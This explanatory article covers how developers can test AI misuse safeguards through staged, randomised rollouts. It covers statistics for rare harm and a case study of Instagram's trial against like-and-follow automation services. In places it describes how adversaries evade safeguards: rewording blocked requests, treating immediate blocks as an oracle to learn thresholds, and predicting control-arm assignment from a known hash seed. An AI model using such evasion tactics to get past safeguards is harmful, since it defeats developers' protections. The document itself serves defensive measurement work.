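# Testing AI safeguards by staged, randomised rollout when adversaries adapt

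## What does it mean to test a safeguard on a random share of traffic?

In a staged, randomised rollout, the operator of an online service gives a change to a small, randomly chosen share of users, compares them with users who still have the old version, and extends the change in steps, stopping or reversing it if the comparison turns out badly. Software companies do this routinely, mostly under the name A/B testing. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the method, that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these experiments a year. AI developers can apply the same method to a safeguard, which is any measure meant to reduce a harmful behaviour, such as a classifier that blocks requests, a changed model or a restriction on certain accounts.

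Suppose a developer has built strict and lenient variants of a misuse classifier, a small model that screens conversations with a chatbot and blocks replies that would help someone write malware. The developer picks 5% of accounts at random and gives half of them the strict variant and half the lenient one. Everyone else keeps the existing system. For two weeks, a separate grader that works the same way on all accounts counts replies that gave real help with something prohibited. Suppose the count per 10,000 accounts is 40 without the classifier, 30 with the lenient variant and 20 with the strict one. If the strict variant doesn't block too many legitimate users, the developer gives it to everyone.

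Each group in such a trial is called an arm, and the control arm keeps the existing system. The treatment share, the fraction of accounts with the new safeguard, is 5%. The unit of assignment is what the trial randomly assigns to an arm. Here it is the account, but it could also be a single request, a conversation or a whole organisation. One actor, meaning the person or group behind the activity, may hold dozens of accounts, and this causes much of the trouble with these trials.

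*A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 studies, divides an A/B test into three phases. First, the team sets the hypothesis, sample, duration and metrics. Then both variants run on the live system. Finally, the team tests the hypothesis and acts on the result, for instance by rolling the feature out to everyone. These tests are worth running because designers are poor judges of their own ideas. According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu, only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were supposed to improve. There is no obvious reason to expect designers of safeguards to judge their ideas better.

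### Why the assignment has to be random

Each account in the example has two potential outcomes, as statisticians call them: the number of harmful completions it would produce over the two weeks with the classifier on, and the number it would produce with the classifier off. The classifier's effect on that account is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this difference, because the account either has the classifier during those two weeks or it doesn't. *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) gives the standard name for this obstacle, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and the standard way around it, which is to estimate the average effect across accounts instead of the effect on each one.

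Random assignment lets us estimate a safeguard's average effect. When accounts are assigned the classifier purely by chance, the accounts without it contain the same mix of students, programmers and criminals, apart from chance differences. Their average therefore estimates what the treated accounts would have done without the classifier. The difference between the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, meaning that the errors would cancel over many repetitions of the random assignment. Any single assignment can still give an inaccurate estimate, especially if a handful of accounts produce most of the harm.

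If the developer had instead switched the classifier on for accounts it already suspected, those accounts would probably show more harmful completions than the rest even if the classifier worked well, and a naive comparison would suggest that it made things worse. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give a real example of how such comparisons mislead. Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users both encounter more errors and value the product more. They also describe an early American trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis that failed because physicians influenced which patients received the drug. Like those physicians, a safety team may mean well when it moves a worrying account into the protected group, but the move biases the comparison.

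Besides randomness, the reasoning above requires each account to have exactly two potential outcomes. This holds only under the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Ding (2023) splits into two conditions in *A First Course in Causal Inference*.

One condition is no interference, meaning that an account's outcome does not depend on which arm other accounts are in. Ding's examples of failure are infectious diseases, where one person's vaccination protects the neighbours, and experiments on networks. In the classifier trial, the condition fails when an actor blocked on one account logs in to another. It can also fail without an attacker. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most ordinary tests in which web platforms compare machine-learning models violate SUTVA, even where users have no contact with one another. For example,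 if the developer retrained the classifier every week on flagged conversations from both arms, what it blocked in one arm would depend on what happened in the other.

The other condition is that each treatment has only one version. Ding mentions studies of smoking, where the type of cigarette may matter. A safeguard trial obviously violates this condition if an engineer adjusts the blocking threshold halfway through. Expanding the rollout can violate it more subtly. If human reviewers check every flag, they may clear the flags from 5% of accounts within the hour but fall days behind at 100%. Everyone then receives a different safeguard from the one in the trial, even though the code is the same.

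When both conditions hold, the analyst can use the outcomes observed in each arm to fill in those missing from the other, as *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2017) explains. Otherwise, the two arms still have different averages, but it is unclear what the difference estimates.

### Three numbers that people take for one another

In the example, the service produced 50 harmful completions per 10,000 accounts in the two weeks before the trial. During the trial, the rate fell to 20 among accounts with the strict classifier, but it also fell to 40 in the control arm, which had no classifier. Perhaps a forum that traded attack prompts had closed, or term had ended. The difference between the arms is 20, so a team that reported the full fall of 30 would wrongly attribute the other 10 to the classifier.

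Microsoft's *A/B Testing and Covid-19* gives an example of this confusion. A measure of user engagement fell steadily in the weeks after a new feature was released, which would normally tempt a team to withdraw it. But Microsoft had released the feature through a randomised test in early March 2020, so it could compare users who had the feature with users who had never received it. The difference between the two groups' engagement was indistinguishable from zero, so withdrawing the feature would not have stopped the decline. Similarly, a safeguard can look effective because misuse was already falling for other reasons.

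The third quantity is the full-rollout effect, which is the difference in outcomes between giving everyone the safeguard and giving it to nobody. Under SUTVA, this equals the average treatment effect, which the difference between arms estimates, so people running simple tests, such as of button colours, rarely need a separate term for it. Without SUTVA, the two can differ greatly. *Elements of estimation theory for causal effects in the presence of network interference* (2017) shows that if any account's outcome may depend on everyone's assignment, each of n accounts has 2ⁿ potential outcomes instead of two. For a service with twenty accounts, that is more than a million per account.

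The full-rollout effect depends on only two of those million arrangements, all twenty accounts treated and none treated, and neither occurs in a trial with two arms. The 5% trial has nineteen accounts outside the treatment group for every protected one. If attackers whom the classifier blocks carry on from control accounts, the harmful activity has moved instead of stopping, which is called displacement. Harm then falls in the treatment arm and rises in the control arm, so the gap between them exaggerates the safeguard's effect. The gap can also understate the benefit if a flag on one account leads the developer to ban the same actor's accounts in the control arm, because harm then falls in both arms. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) states that, with interference, the usual comparison is generally a biased estimate of the average treatment effect.

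A safety decision should be based on the full-rollout effect, because the developer is deciding whether to apply the classifier to everyone, and what matters is the total harm the service then does. Comparing harm before and after full rollout captures a service in which everyone is treated, but it also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Comparing the trial's arms removes those outside effects, but interference between the arms can distort the result. Estimating the full-rollout effect from either comparison requires an argument about how people will behave, and the trial's data may not be enough to support one.

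Random assignment protects the comparison during the two weeks of the trial, but a decision to deploy concerns the months afterwards, when the users may be different people or the same people with different habits. Microsoft says "We can't know" whether a measured effect will last, and advises running the comparison again as circumstances change. One way is to keep a holdout, a small control arm that stays without the safeguard after everyone else has it.

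### Canary, shadow and trusted-access releases

Several other practices also expose a change gradually, and developers' announcements do not always make clear which one they mean.

A canary release is a small first stage meant to catch faults. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance for engineers who run large services, defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. In the chapter's worked example, a defective release fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits the overall error rate to 1%, and engineers can roll it back before most users notice. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", but its purpose is different, so its size, duration and metrics differ too. An early canary stage looks for crashes and failed requests, which show up quickly. A canary for the misuse classifier would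 show within hours if it were blocking all chemistry homework, but would almost certainly be too small and too brief to show whether rare misuse had declined.

Canaries also tend to split traffic at the network level, so one user's requests can reach both the canary and the control. Google warns that the canary's response to one request can alter the client's next request, which may go to the control. Google treats this as an engineering nuisance, but in a test of a misuse classifier, the same sequence occurs when someone receives a refusal from the canary, rewords the question and gets an answer from the control.

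In a shadow deployment, the safeguard runs on real traffic and the developer records its decisions without acting on them. Google describes a similar method, "traffic teeing", in which the test system receives a copy of the traffic and its responses are discarded. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a new misuse classifier at Anthropic in shadow deployment and found that it flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a 0.38% refusal rate for the previous generation. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but a classifier in shadow deployment refuses nothing, so the figure is how often it would have intervened. That is a good measure of the burden on ordinary users, but it doesn't show how attackers respond to a block, because the classifier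 blocked no one. To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues relied on over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system.

Trusted access is staged but not random. The developer first gives a powerful model to users it has chosen, watches them, and then gives more users access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to let a group of testers use its model Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, with access through a programme named Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that these testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, and that it would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts first, planned to phase in trusted partners, and later opened it to paying customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini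 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. The partners belong to a scheme that, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, is meant to give a head start to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services.

There are good reasons to release a dangerous capability in that order, but it is a nearly useless way to measure misuse. The developer picked the early users because they were unlikely to misuse the model, so a low rate of misuse would be expected with or without safeguards, and there is no control arm for comparison. The early stage can show whether the safeguards get in the way of legitimate security work. A developer could combine these practices by running a classifier in shadow, then as a canary, then in a randomised trial, but only the randomised trial is designed to estimate how much the safeguard changes behaviour.

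### Adversaries that adapt

An adaptive adversary is an actor, or an AI system, that changes its behaviour in response to a safeguard to keep reaching its goal. An ordinary product test can ignore such adversaries because hardly anyone has a motive to defeat the thing under test. When Microsoft's search engine Bing tried longer headlines on advertisements, in a test that Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount, revenue rose by 12%, and no user had reason to open a second account to get the short headlines back. In a safeguard trial, the safeguard frustrates the same people who produce the measured outcome. They may be a tiny fraction of accounts, but they cause nearly all of the harm counted, so averaging over all accounts does not make their reactions negligible. They can look for an account in the control arm, which breaks the no-interference condition, or learn what the classifier misses, which changes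 the population between the trial and the rollout. Such reactions are routine. Cunningham and colleagues write that adversaries "typically develop new attacks" against defences that used to work, and Anthropic reports that jailbreaks, the techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, have evolved to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses. The example's rate of 20 harmful completions per 10,000 accounts therefore reflects the behaviour of attackers who had faced the strict classifier for at most two weeks, while 95% of accounts still had neither variant.

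## How is such a trial set up and analysed?

The misuse-classifier trial depended on many unstated decisions, such as which accounts were eligible, how the software picked 5% of them and when the team could look at the results. Small mistakes in these decisions do little harm in ordinary product tests, because those tests measure common behaviour. A safeguard trial counts rare events, so a careless design can produce an apparent effect much larger than the real one.

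### Decisions to make before launch

*Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide from Microsoft's experimentation team, recommends starting with a hypothesis that the chosen metrics could disprove. For the classifier, the hypothesis might be that the strict variant at least halves the number of accounts that obtain working malware within two weeks, while blocking no more than 0.1% of legitimate conversations. Writing this down fixes the outcome, the duration, the size of effect that matters and the share of legitimate conversations the developer is willing to block. The same document should set the blocking threshold and the rule for moving from one stage to the next. Otherwise a team with disappointing results could lower its standard for success or retune the classifier halfway through, even without meaning to cheat.

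The next decision is the unit of assignment. If the trial assigns requests or conversations, a blocked user can reach the control arm just by trying again. Assigning accounts makes this harder, and assigning organisations makes it harder still but leaves far fewer units to compare. Microsoft also says the identifier has to be stable. *A/B Testing: Beyond Randomized Experiments*, a chapter of an online textbook on causal inference, cites data from Facebook's advertising service in which over half of users had more than one browser cookie within a month. If a service assigns cookies, such a user moves between arms and the measured difference shrinks towards zero. Assigning accounts that require a login solves this for most people, but not for an actor with dozens of accounts. The best unit for a misuse trial is therefore usually the actor, as far as the developer can link accounts by payment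 card, device or phone number, though it will never find all the links.

The software then assigns the units by hashing their identifiers. A hash function turns an identifier, together with an extra string called a seed, into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the numbers run from 0 to 999, giving the classifier to accounts with numbers 0 to 9 creates a treatment share of 1%. To reach 5%, the developer adds numbers 10 to 49, so nobody who already has the classifier loses it. A new seed reshuffles the accounts for the next trial.

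The textbook chapter recommends fast hash functions over cryptographic ones, since assignment normally needs no secrecy.

A safeguard trial needs secrecy, because someone who knows the assignment function and its seed can work out which usernames will land in the control arm, and can then choose one of them if users pick their own names. Assigning users with a cryptographic hash and a secret key prevents this.

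Eligibility rules should use only facts from before the assignment, such as an account's age or country. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bing test in which analysts instead split users by whether they had seen a certain kind of extra link. Visits per user rose in both groups but not overall. The new version showed the links to fewer people, and those who changed groups were less active than the group they left but more active than the group they joined, so both averages went up. A safety team would make the same mistake if it compared only flagged accounts when the safeguard changes which accounts get flagged.

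A simple check, counting the accounts in each arm, catches many errors of this kind. With 942,000 accounts and an even split, chance will rarely move either arm more than about 1,000 accounts from 471,000. A gap of several thousand, which Dmitriev and colleagues call a sample ratio mismatch, means that something is removing accounts from one arm. In a safeguard trial, the likely cause is a data pipeline that drops suspended accounts.

 

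Before launch, the developer also records the outcome in both future arms for a few weeks. Neither arm has the safeguard yet, so any difference is due to chance or a fault in the assignment. Microsoft routinely runs this comparison. It also tries a couple of hundred random seeds for the assignment and keeps the one that leaves the fewest significant differences between the arms.

### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

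The earlier period can also enter the estimate itself. Suppose the treated arm had 100 harmful cases a week before the launch and 60 after it, while an equally large control arm went from 100 to 90. The treated arm fell by 40, but the control arm suggests that 10 of those cases would have disappeared anyway. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −40 + 10 = −30

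In relative terms, the treated arm had 60 cases where 90 would have been expected, a fall of one third.

The simple difference after launch, 60 − 90, is also −30 here because the arms started level. Random assignment makes them level on average, so a randomised trial doesn't need data from the earlier period to avoid bias. Subtracting each arm's earlier figure helps when one arm happens to start with more abusers. If the treated arm had gone from 110 to 70, the simple difference would be −20 and the difference-in-differences −30.

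Subtracting each account's earlier outcome from its later one can also make the estimate less precise, because part of any gap at the start is noise that would have disappeared anyway. If the two outcomes have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the change is 2(1 − r) times that of the later outcome alone, so subtraction adds noise whenever r is below 0.5. A regression subtracts only as much as the earlier data predict, which multiplies the variance by 1 − r². With r = 0.3, subtraction raises the variance by 40% and regression lowers it by 9%. For serious misuse r is probably low, because many of the accounts that cause harm in a given week did not exist the week before.

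### How many accounts does rare harm require?

The classifier example had 40 harmful replies per 10,000 accounts in the control arm. The outcomes that worry developers most are much rarer. Suppose that one account in 10,000 obtains seriously dangerous help, and that the developer wants to detect a fall to half that rate. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of accounts in each of two equal arms:

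n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.000075, and δ is the difference between them, 0.00005. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, and z₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The formula gives about 471,000 accounts per arm. The developer should expect about 47 cases in the control arm and 24 in the treated arm, so the result would depend on about 70 cases among nearly a million accounts. Testing a safeguard that cut the harm by only a tenth would require about 15 million accounts per arm.

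Running the trial for longer has limited benefit. The textbook chapter describes a Bing experiment in which nine days brought in only about two and a half times as many users as the first day, because the same people kept coming back.

Treating a small share of accounts reduces the number that must be treated but makes the whole trial larger. For rare events, the variance of the difference is roughly the treated rate divided by the number of treated accounts, plus the control rate divided by the number of control accounts. With 99 control accounts for every treated one, the second term is very small, and about 160,000 treated accounts seem to be enough, but the trial needs 16 million accounts in total instead of 942,000. Zhou and colleagues point out that this can be worthwhile online, where control users cost almost nothing.

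But those 160,000 accounts should produce only 16 cases if the classifier does nothing and 8 if it halves the harm. The formula assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which describes counts this small poorly. An exact test avoids that assumption. If the classifier has no effect, each case in the trial has a 1% chance of being in the treated arm, and the test uses this to calculate the probability of seeing as few treated cases as were observed, or fewer. When 16 are expected, 8 or fewer occur about 2.2% of the time, just inside the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows in each direction, so the developer could claim an effect with 8 cases but not with 9. A classifier that halves the harm will leave 8 or fewer cases only about 59% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes roughly 260,000 treated accounts, out of 26 million.

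With an ordinary t-test, 9 cases would also count as a pass, because a low count also lowers the test's estimate of the noise. A useless classifier would then pass about 4.3% of the time instead of 2.5%. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is general when outcomes are skewed and the arms are unequal in size. False positives become too common in one direction and too rare in the other, so the total rate can look correct. Gong, Wang and colleagues drew both arms from the same data on videos published per user, where 5 to 10% of users had made 60 to 70% of the videos. With 9,000 users split 5 to 1, the t-test falsely showed a difference in one direction almost 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% treatment share, the simpler of their two formulas gives about 69 million accounts as the number needed to bring the false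 positive rate in each direction within one percentage point of its intended level. That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a smoother outcome than a yes or no, but a trial with 16 million accounts is well short of it.

### When one actor has ten accounts

All these figures treat accounts as independent, and an actor who finds a working attack prompt will use it on every account. If the trial assigns whole actors to arms, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

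design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of accounts per actor and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two accounts with the same owner. Ten accounts with the same owner provide ten separate observations if ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1. With ten accounts per actor and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which raises the required sample from 471,000 accounts per arm to about 2.6 million. This correction matters even though most users have a single account, because the noise comes from the accounts that produce the harm.

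The formula also assumes that every actor has the same number of accounts. Zhou and colleagues avoid this assumption by calculating the variance from each user's total and number of observations. In their small example, where users have several sessions each, the ordinary formula gives 1,440 sessions per arm and the corrected one gives about 3,990. Ignoring the correlation between a user's sessions can also produce false positives. In one of their simulations, with 20 sessions per user and too few users, the false positive rate was 26% instead of 5%.

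A developer could avoid the design effect by assigning each account separately. The trial would need fewer accounts, but displacement of activity between an actor's own accounts would bias the result.

### Looking at the results before the end

A safety team can't leave a trial unchecked for two weeks, because the new classifier might be blocking a hospital. But an ordinary significance test controls the false positive rate only for a single analysis at a time fixed in advance. If the team checks five times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, a useless safeguard passes about 14% of the time instead of 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates an extreme case, with a check after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, and finds that the false positive rate is severely inflated. Extending a trial because the result is not yet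 significant also inflates the rate. Dmitriev and colleagues describe stopping early and extending for these reasons as very common mistakes at Microsoft.

Sequential methods account for the extra looks. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) defines p-values that remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) defines the equivalent for intervals, a confidence sequence, as a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. An ordinary 95% interval has that coverage only at one moment.

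An interval that stays valid under repeated checking is wider than an ordinary one. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a sequential test for releases at Uber. Its 95% interval extends at least three standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. The test lets the system check results every hour and stop a bad release early. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, report that Adobe has built such intervals into a commercial testing service.

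These intervals also rely on the bell curve, so they are unreliable when there are only a handful of cases. For rare harm, the analyst can use a sequential test, which takes the cases one at a time. With a 1% treatment share, a new case has a 1% chance of coming from the treated arm if the classifier is useless and about a 0.5% chance if it halves the harm. The analyst keeps a running ratio of the probability of the observed cases if the classifier halves the harm to their probability if it is useless. Each control case raises the ratio by 0.5%, and each treated case roughly halves it. If the classifier is useless and the cases are independent, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks it. If the classifier halves the harm, 16 million accounts should produce 1,584 control cases and 8 treated ones. The ratio would then be about 11, which is below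 20, so the trial would have to continue.

The team can monitor wrongly blocked conversations with a sequential test, since these are common enough to reveal a bad classifier within hours. Misuse is rare, so the team can wait until the planned end of the trial to assess it.

### Widening the rollout

Microsoft suggests trying a change on employees or volunteer testers first, then on 1%, 5% and 10% of ordinary users. Employees will notice if the classifier breaks the product, but they are useless for estimating misuse. Zhao and colleagues give an example that goes from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% in five days. One-day stages are long enough to find crashes. Zhao and colleagues also propose widening only when the trial has enough power, which the developer should do for an outcome that needs hundreds of thousands of treated accounts.

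If the treatment share changes during the trial, pooling the data from different periods can give a misleading estimate of the classifier's effect. Suppose a million new accounts arrive each week and the classifier does nothing. In the first week, an attack campaign produces 20 cases per 10,000 accounts. In the second week, the rate falls to 5 per 10,000, and the developer raises the treatment share from 1% to 50%.

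| | Treated accounts | Treated cases | Control accounts | Control cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 990,000 | 1,980 |
| Week 2 | 500,000 | 250 | 500,000 | 250 |
| Pooled | 510,000 | 270 | 1,490,000 | 2,230 |
| Pooled rate per 10,000 | 5.3 | | 15.0 | |

The arms have identical rates in each week, but pooling the weeks shows a fall of 65% because nearly all the treated accounts arrived in the quiet week. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* simulates two million users of a sports site and finds that this bias can lead an experimenter to deploy the worse version.

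The blog's remedy is to compare the arms within each period, then average the results using the same period weights for both arms. In the example, this gives an effect of zero. Using only the final period can also work, but people who first appear late tend to be infrequent users, so they may not represent everyone. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the arms equal at every stage. At the 1% stage, 1% of accounts are treated, 1% are controls and the other 98% are left out of the analysis. This removes the imbalance but leaves most of the control data unused. To put 471,000 accounts in each arm at this stage, the service would need 47 million accounts. For rare harm, comparing within periods and keeping every control account seems better.

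Some companies use an algorithm called a multi-armed bandit to shift traffic during a trial towards whichever arm seems to be performing best. In the blog's simulation, the bandit usually picked the wrong arm, and it produced fewer sign-ups than a plain test in 267 of 300 runs. Because misuse comes in campaigns, a bandit would be a poor choice for a safeguard trial.

Staging the rollout also provides evidence of whether the two arms affect each other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proposes watching the average over both arms as the treatment share grows. In the classifier example, the control arm had 40 harmful replies per 10,000 accounts and the strict variant had 20. If the arms don't affect each other, the average should be 39 with 5% treated and 30 with 50% treated. If it stays near 39, the harm has probably moved between arms. The average also changes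 for outside reasons, so this works better as a warning than as an estimate.

After the last stage, the developer keeps a holdout, perhaps 1% of accounts, to see whether the effect lasts. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a prompt in Microsoft's Edge browser that raised clicks on a list of favourite sites by 2%, but the whole gain came from the visit in which people first saw the prompt. A 1% holdout has the same small counts as a 1% treatment arm, so the developer will be slow to detect that a safeguard against rare harm has stopped working.

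### Why the best variant disappoints

Developers often test several variants and extend the one with the best result. That result usually overstates how well the variant works, because a variant can win partly by luck. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this the winner's curse. If five variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the one with the best result will on average look 1.16 standard errors better than it is.

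If five variants each halve the harm and each is tested on 471,000 accounts, each should have about 24 cases, with a standard error of about 5. The variant with the fewest cases will have about 18 on average, so compared with a control arm with 47 cases, it will seem to cut the harm by 62% instead of 50%.

Even a trial of a single variant can overstate the variant's effect if the developer acts only on significant results. Zhou and colleagues show that in a trial with 80% power, the observed effect is significant only if it is at least 0.7 times the effect the trial was designed to detect. A trial designed to detect a 50% fall therefore gives a significant result only if the observed fall is about 35% or more, so if the true fall is 20%, every significant result will exaggerate it.

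The simplest remedy is to run the winner again and estimate its effect only from the new data. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test that improved a key metric with a p-value of 0.029. The team repeated it with twice the traffic and found no significant change. When a second run is impractical, developers can use a statistical correction instead. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes one that pulls surprising estimates towards what earlier experiments suggest. Such a method depends on the earlier experiments being a fair guide, and few developers have run many safeguard trials.

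Berman and colleagues find that the best correction depends on the decision. Cross-fitting, which chooses the winner with one part of the data and estimates its effect with another, was best at removing bias when the variants were similar. If the developer only wants to pick the best variant, it should use all the data without correction, because the variant with the highest result is still the best guess even though luck inflates its estimate. The correction matters when the developer wants to know how much harm will remain after the rollout.

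### Measuring harm independently of the safeguard

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows how many harmful cases occurred. In practice, it knows only how many it detected, and the safeguard can also change the share it detects. Suppose 1,000 real cases occur in the control arm and the developer detects 60% of them, or 600. In an equally large treated arm, 900 real cases occur, but the developer detects only 20%, or 180, because attackers have reworded their requests to get past the classifier. Recorded cases are then 70% lower in the treated arm although real cases are only 10% lower, and a larger trial would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

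A trial is most likely to overstate how much a safeguard reduces abuse when the developer counts the classifier's own flags, because people who learn to evade the classifier also disappear from the count. A safeguard that makes abuse easier to report may instead seem to increase it.

Ordinary product tests have run into similar trouble by accident. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Skype experiment in which a new way of delivering notifications unexpectedly changed the figures for calls. The new method kept the app awake a few seconds longer, so it had time to send more of its activity logs. On the news site MSN, some people shown a longer slide show became so active that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data, so engagement seemed to fall. A safeguard trial has the same problem if the analysis leaves out accounts that the safeguard has suspended.

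Rates can also mislead if the safeguard changes the denominator. When MSN moved a group of links higher up the page, clicks rose by 74% but views rose by 200%, so the share of views that led to a click fell by 40%. Similarly, a blocked user may open five more conversations before getting an answer, which lowers the harmful share of conversations without changing the number of harmful answers. Dividing by the number of accounts originally assigned to each arm avoids this, because the safeguard cannot change that number.

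One independent measure is a random sample of conversations from each arm, labelled by people who don't know which arm each came from. The sample has to include conversations that no detector flagged. If one in 10,000 conversations is a real case, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one, and reviewers who wrongly label 0.1% of harmless conversations would add ten false ones, so every positive label needs a second review. To sample more efficiently, the developer can score all conversations with an old detector that stays unchanged during the trial. Reviewers then read every high-scoring conversation and, say, one in 100 of the rest, and count each case from the second group 100 times. The estimate remains unbiased even if attackers have learned to score low, although it becomes noisier.

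Decoy accounts suit harms that have a target. The developer creates accounts that look like ordinary users, places them in both arms and counts the scams or spam they receive. This measures what reaches a victim, whether or not a detector notices it. Decoys are less useful when a chatbot helps someone write malware in private. Experienced attackers may also recognise them.

Investigators can use test purchases to measure a safeguard's effect on abuse that is sold, such as the automation services that Instagram has tested safeguards against. They buy the service for accounts in each arm and record whether it delivers, how quickly and at what price. If the service still works at the old price, the safeguard has probably done the seller little harm, even if the number of flagged accounts has fallen sharply.

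## What happened when Instagram tested safeguards against automation services?

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and the University of California, San Diego, tested two safeguards on Instagram against companies that sell likes and followers. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which is probably the clearest published example of a staged, randomised rollout against organised adversaries with money at stake.

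A customer of an account automation service hands over an Instagram username and password, and the service's software then likes and follows other people from the customer's account. Boostgram, Instalex and Instazood targeted strangers, hoping that some would like or follow the customer in return. Hublaagram and Followersgratis had their customers' accounts like and follow one another, an arrangement called a collusion network. Instalex and Instazood were franchises of one parent company and their traffic was indistinguishable, so the researchers treated them as one service. They left out Followersgratis because Instagram's systems already controlled it.

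That left three services. Over 90 days in late 2017, Hublaagram had about a million customers, the two franchises 122,000 and Boostgram 12,000. Only about 5% of Hublaagram's customers paid for anything, but the researchers estimated the three services' combined revenue at about $1.4 million a month. At least two thirds of each service's revenue came from customers who had paid before, so a service that stopped delivering could lose much of its revenue.

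### Ten bins of accounts

Instagram could identify the services' customers but did not want to block their accounts outright, because the customers also used those accounts normally. The trial instead targeted unusually high activity, with safeguards that affected only an account's likes and follows above a daily threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each network that the services used, such as a hosting company's. Where a network also carried ordinary users, the threshold was the 99th percentile of those users' daily activity, so at most about 1% of them would exceed it. Where a network carried only the services' traffic, the threshold was the 25th percentile, which most accounts there would exceed.

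The researchers then divided Instagram's accounts into ten bins of equal size. In one bin, Instagram immediately blocked likes and follows above the threshold. In another, it removed follows above the threshold after a day; delayed removal was not possible for likes. A third bin was the control, and the other seven were not part of the comparison. This narrow stage lasted six weeks and treated at most 20% of each service's customers.

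DeKoven and colleagues say that accounts were divided into bins deterministically, so an account always landed in the same bin, but they don't give the rule. A hash of the account's identifier would be deterministic and still as good as random. The split shows no obvious sign of being lopsided, since in a later stage the control bin held 10% of the accounts and had 10% of Boostgram's follows above the threshold.

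The researchers calculated the thresholds at the start of each stage and then froze them. If they had kept updating them, a service could have manipulated the thresholds and changed how many ordinary users the safeguards affected.

The researchers also measured abuse separately from the safeguard. Instagram identified the services' activity by signals such as the type of action and the internet address it came from, so follows that stayed under the threshold still counted. The researchers had found these signals partly by registering more than 150 decoy accounts with the services and leaving another 50 idle. The idle accounts received no likes or follows, so all activity on the registered decoys came from the services. During the trial, the researchers used paid decoys to track how each service reacted. They treat their counts as a lower bound because Instagram's signals may have missed some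 of the activity.

### Blocking showed the services where the limit was

When Instagram began blocking follows, all three services reacted at once. On blocked accounts, Boostgram cut the median number of follows to just under the threshold and then kept testing that limit. The pattern looked automated, and the researchers found that publicly available code for one of the services included a routine for detecting blocks.

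An immediate block lets an attacker work out the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 follows a day and a service attempts 300. The first 100 succeed and the next one fails, so the service knows the limit by the end of the first day. It can then make 99 follows a day and occasionally try a few more to see whether the limit has moved. DeKoven and colleagues describe blocking as an "oracle" for what Instagram can detect. Keeping the threshold fixed for six weeks made the trial easier to interpret, but it also meant that services could rely on what they had learned for the rest of that time.

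Only Hublaagram reacted when Instagram blocked likes, and it took about three weeks to do so, perhaps because it first had to write software to detect the blocks. A two-week trial would have ended before Hublaagram reacted, making it look as if blocking likes provoked no reaction.

The researchers suspect that Hublaagram reacted because likes were its main source of income. Likes made up 64% of Boostgram's activity, about the same share as Hublaagram's, so volume alone can't explain why the two services responded differently. But Hublaagram sold likes to its customers, whereas Boostgram liked other users' posts on its customers' behalf, hoping those users would reciprocate. In the decoy tests, fewer than 4% of Boostgram's likes received a like in return, while over 10% of its follows received a follow. Boostgram could probably lose many of its likes without its customers noticing.

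None of the services reacted to delayed removal. They kept making follows that Instagram removed the next day, which they could have discovered only by going back to check. DeKoven and colleagues argue that both safeguards ultimately had the same benefit, because both reduced follows to the threshold, but that delayed removal is the better long-term strategy because it doesn't alert the services.

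I'm less sure that the benefit was the same.

 

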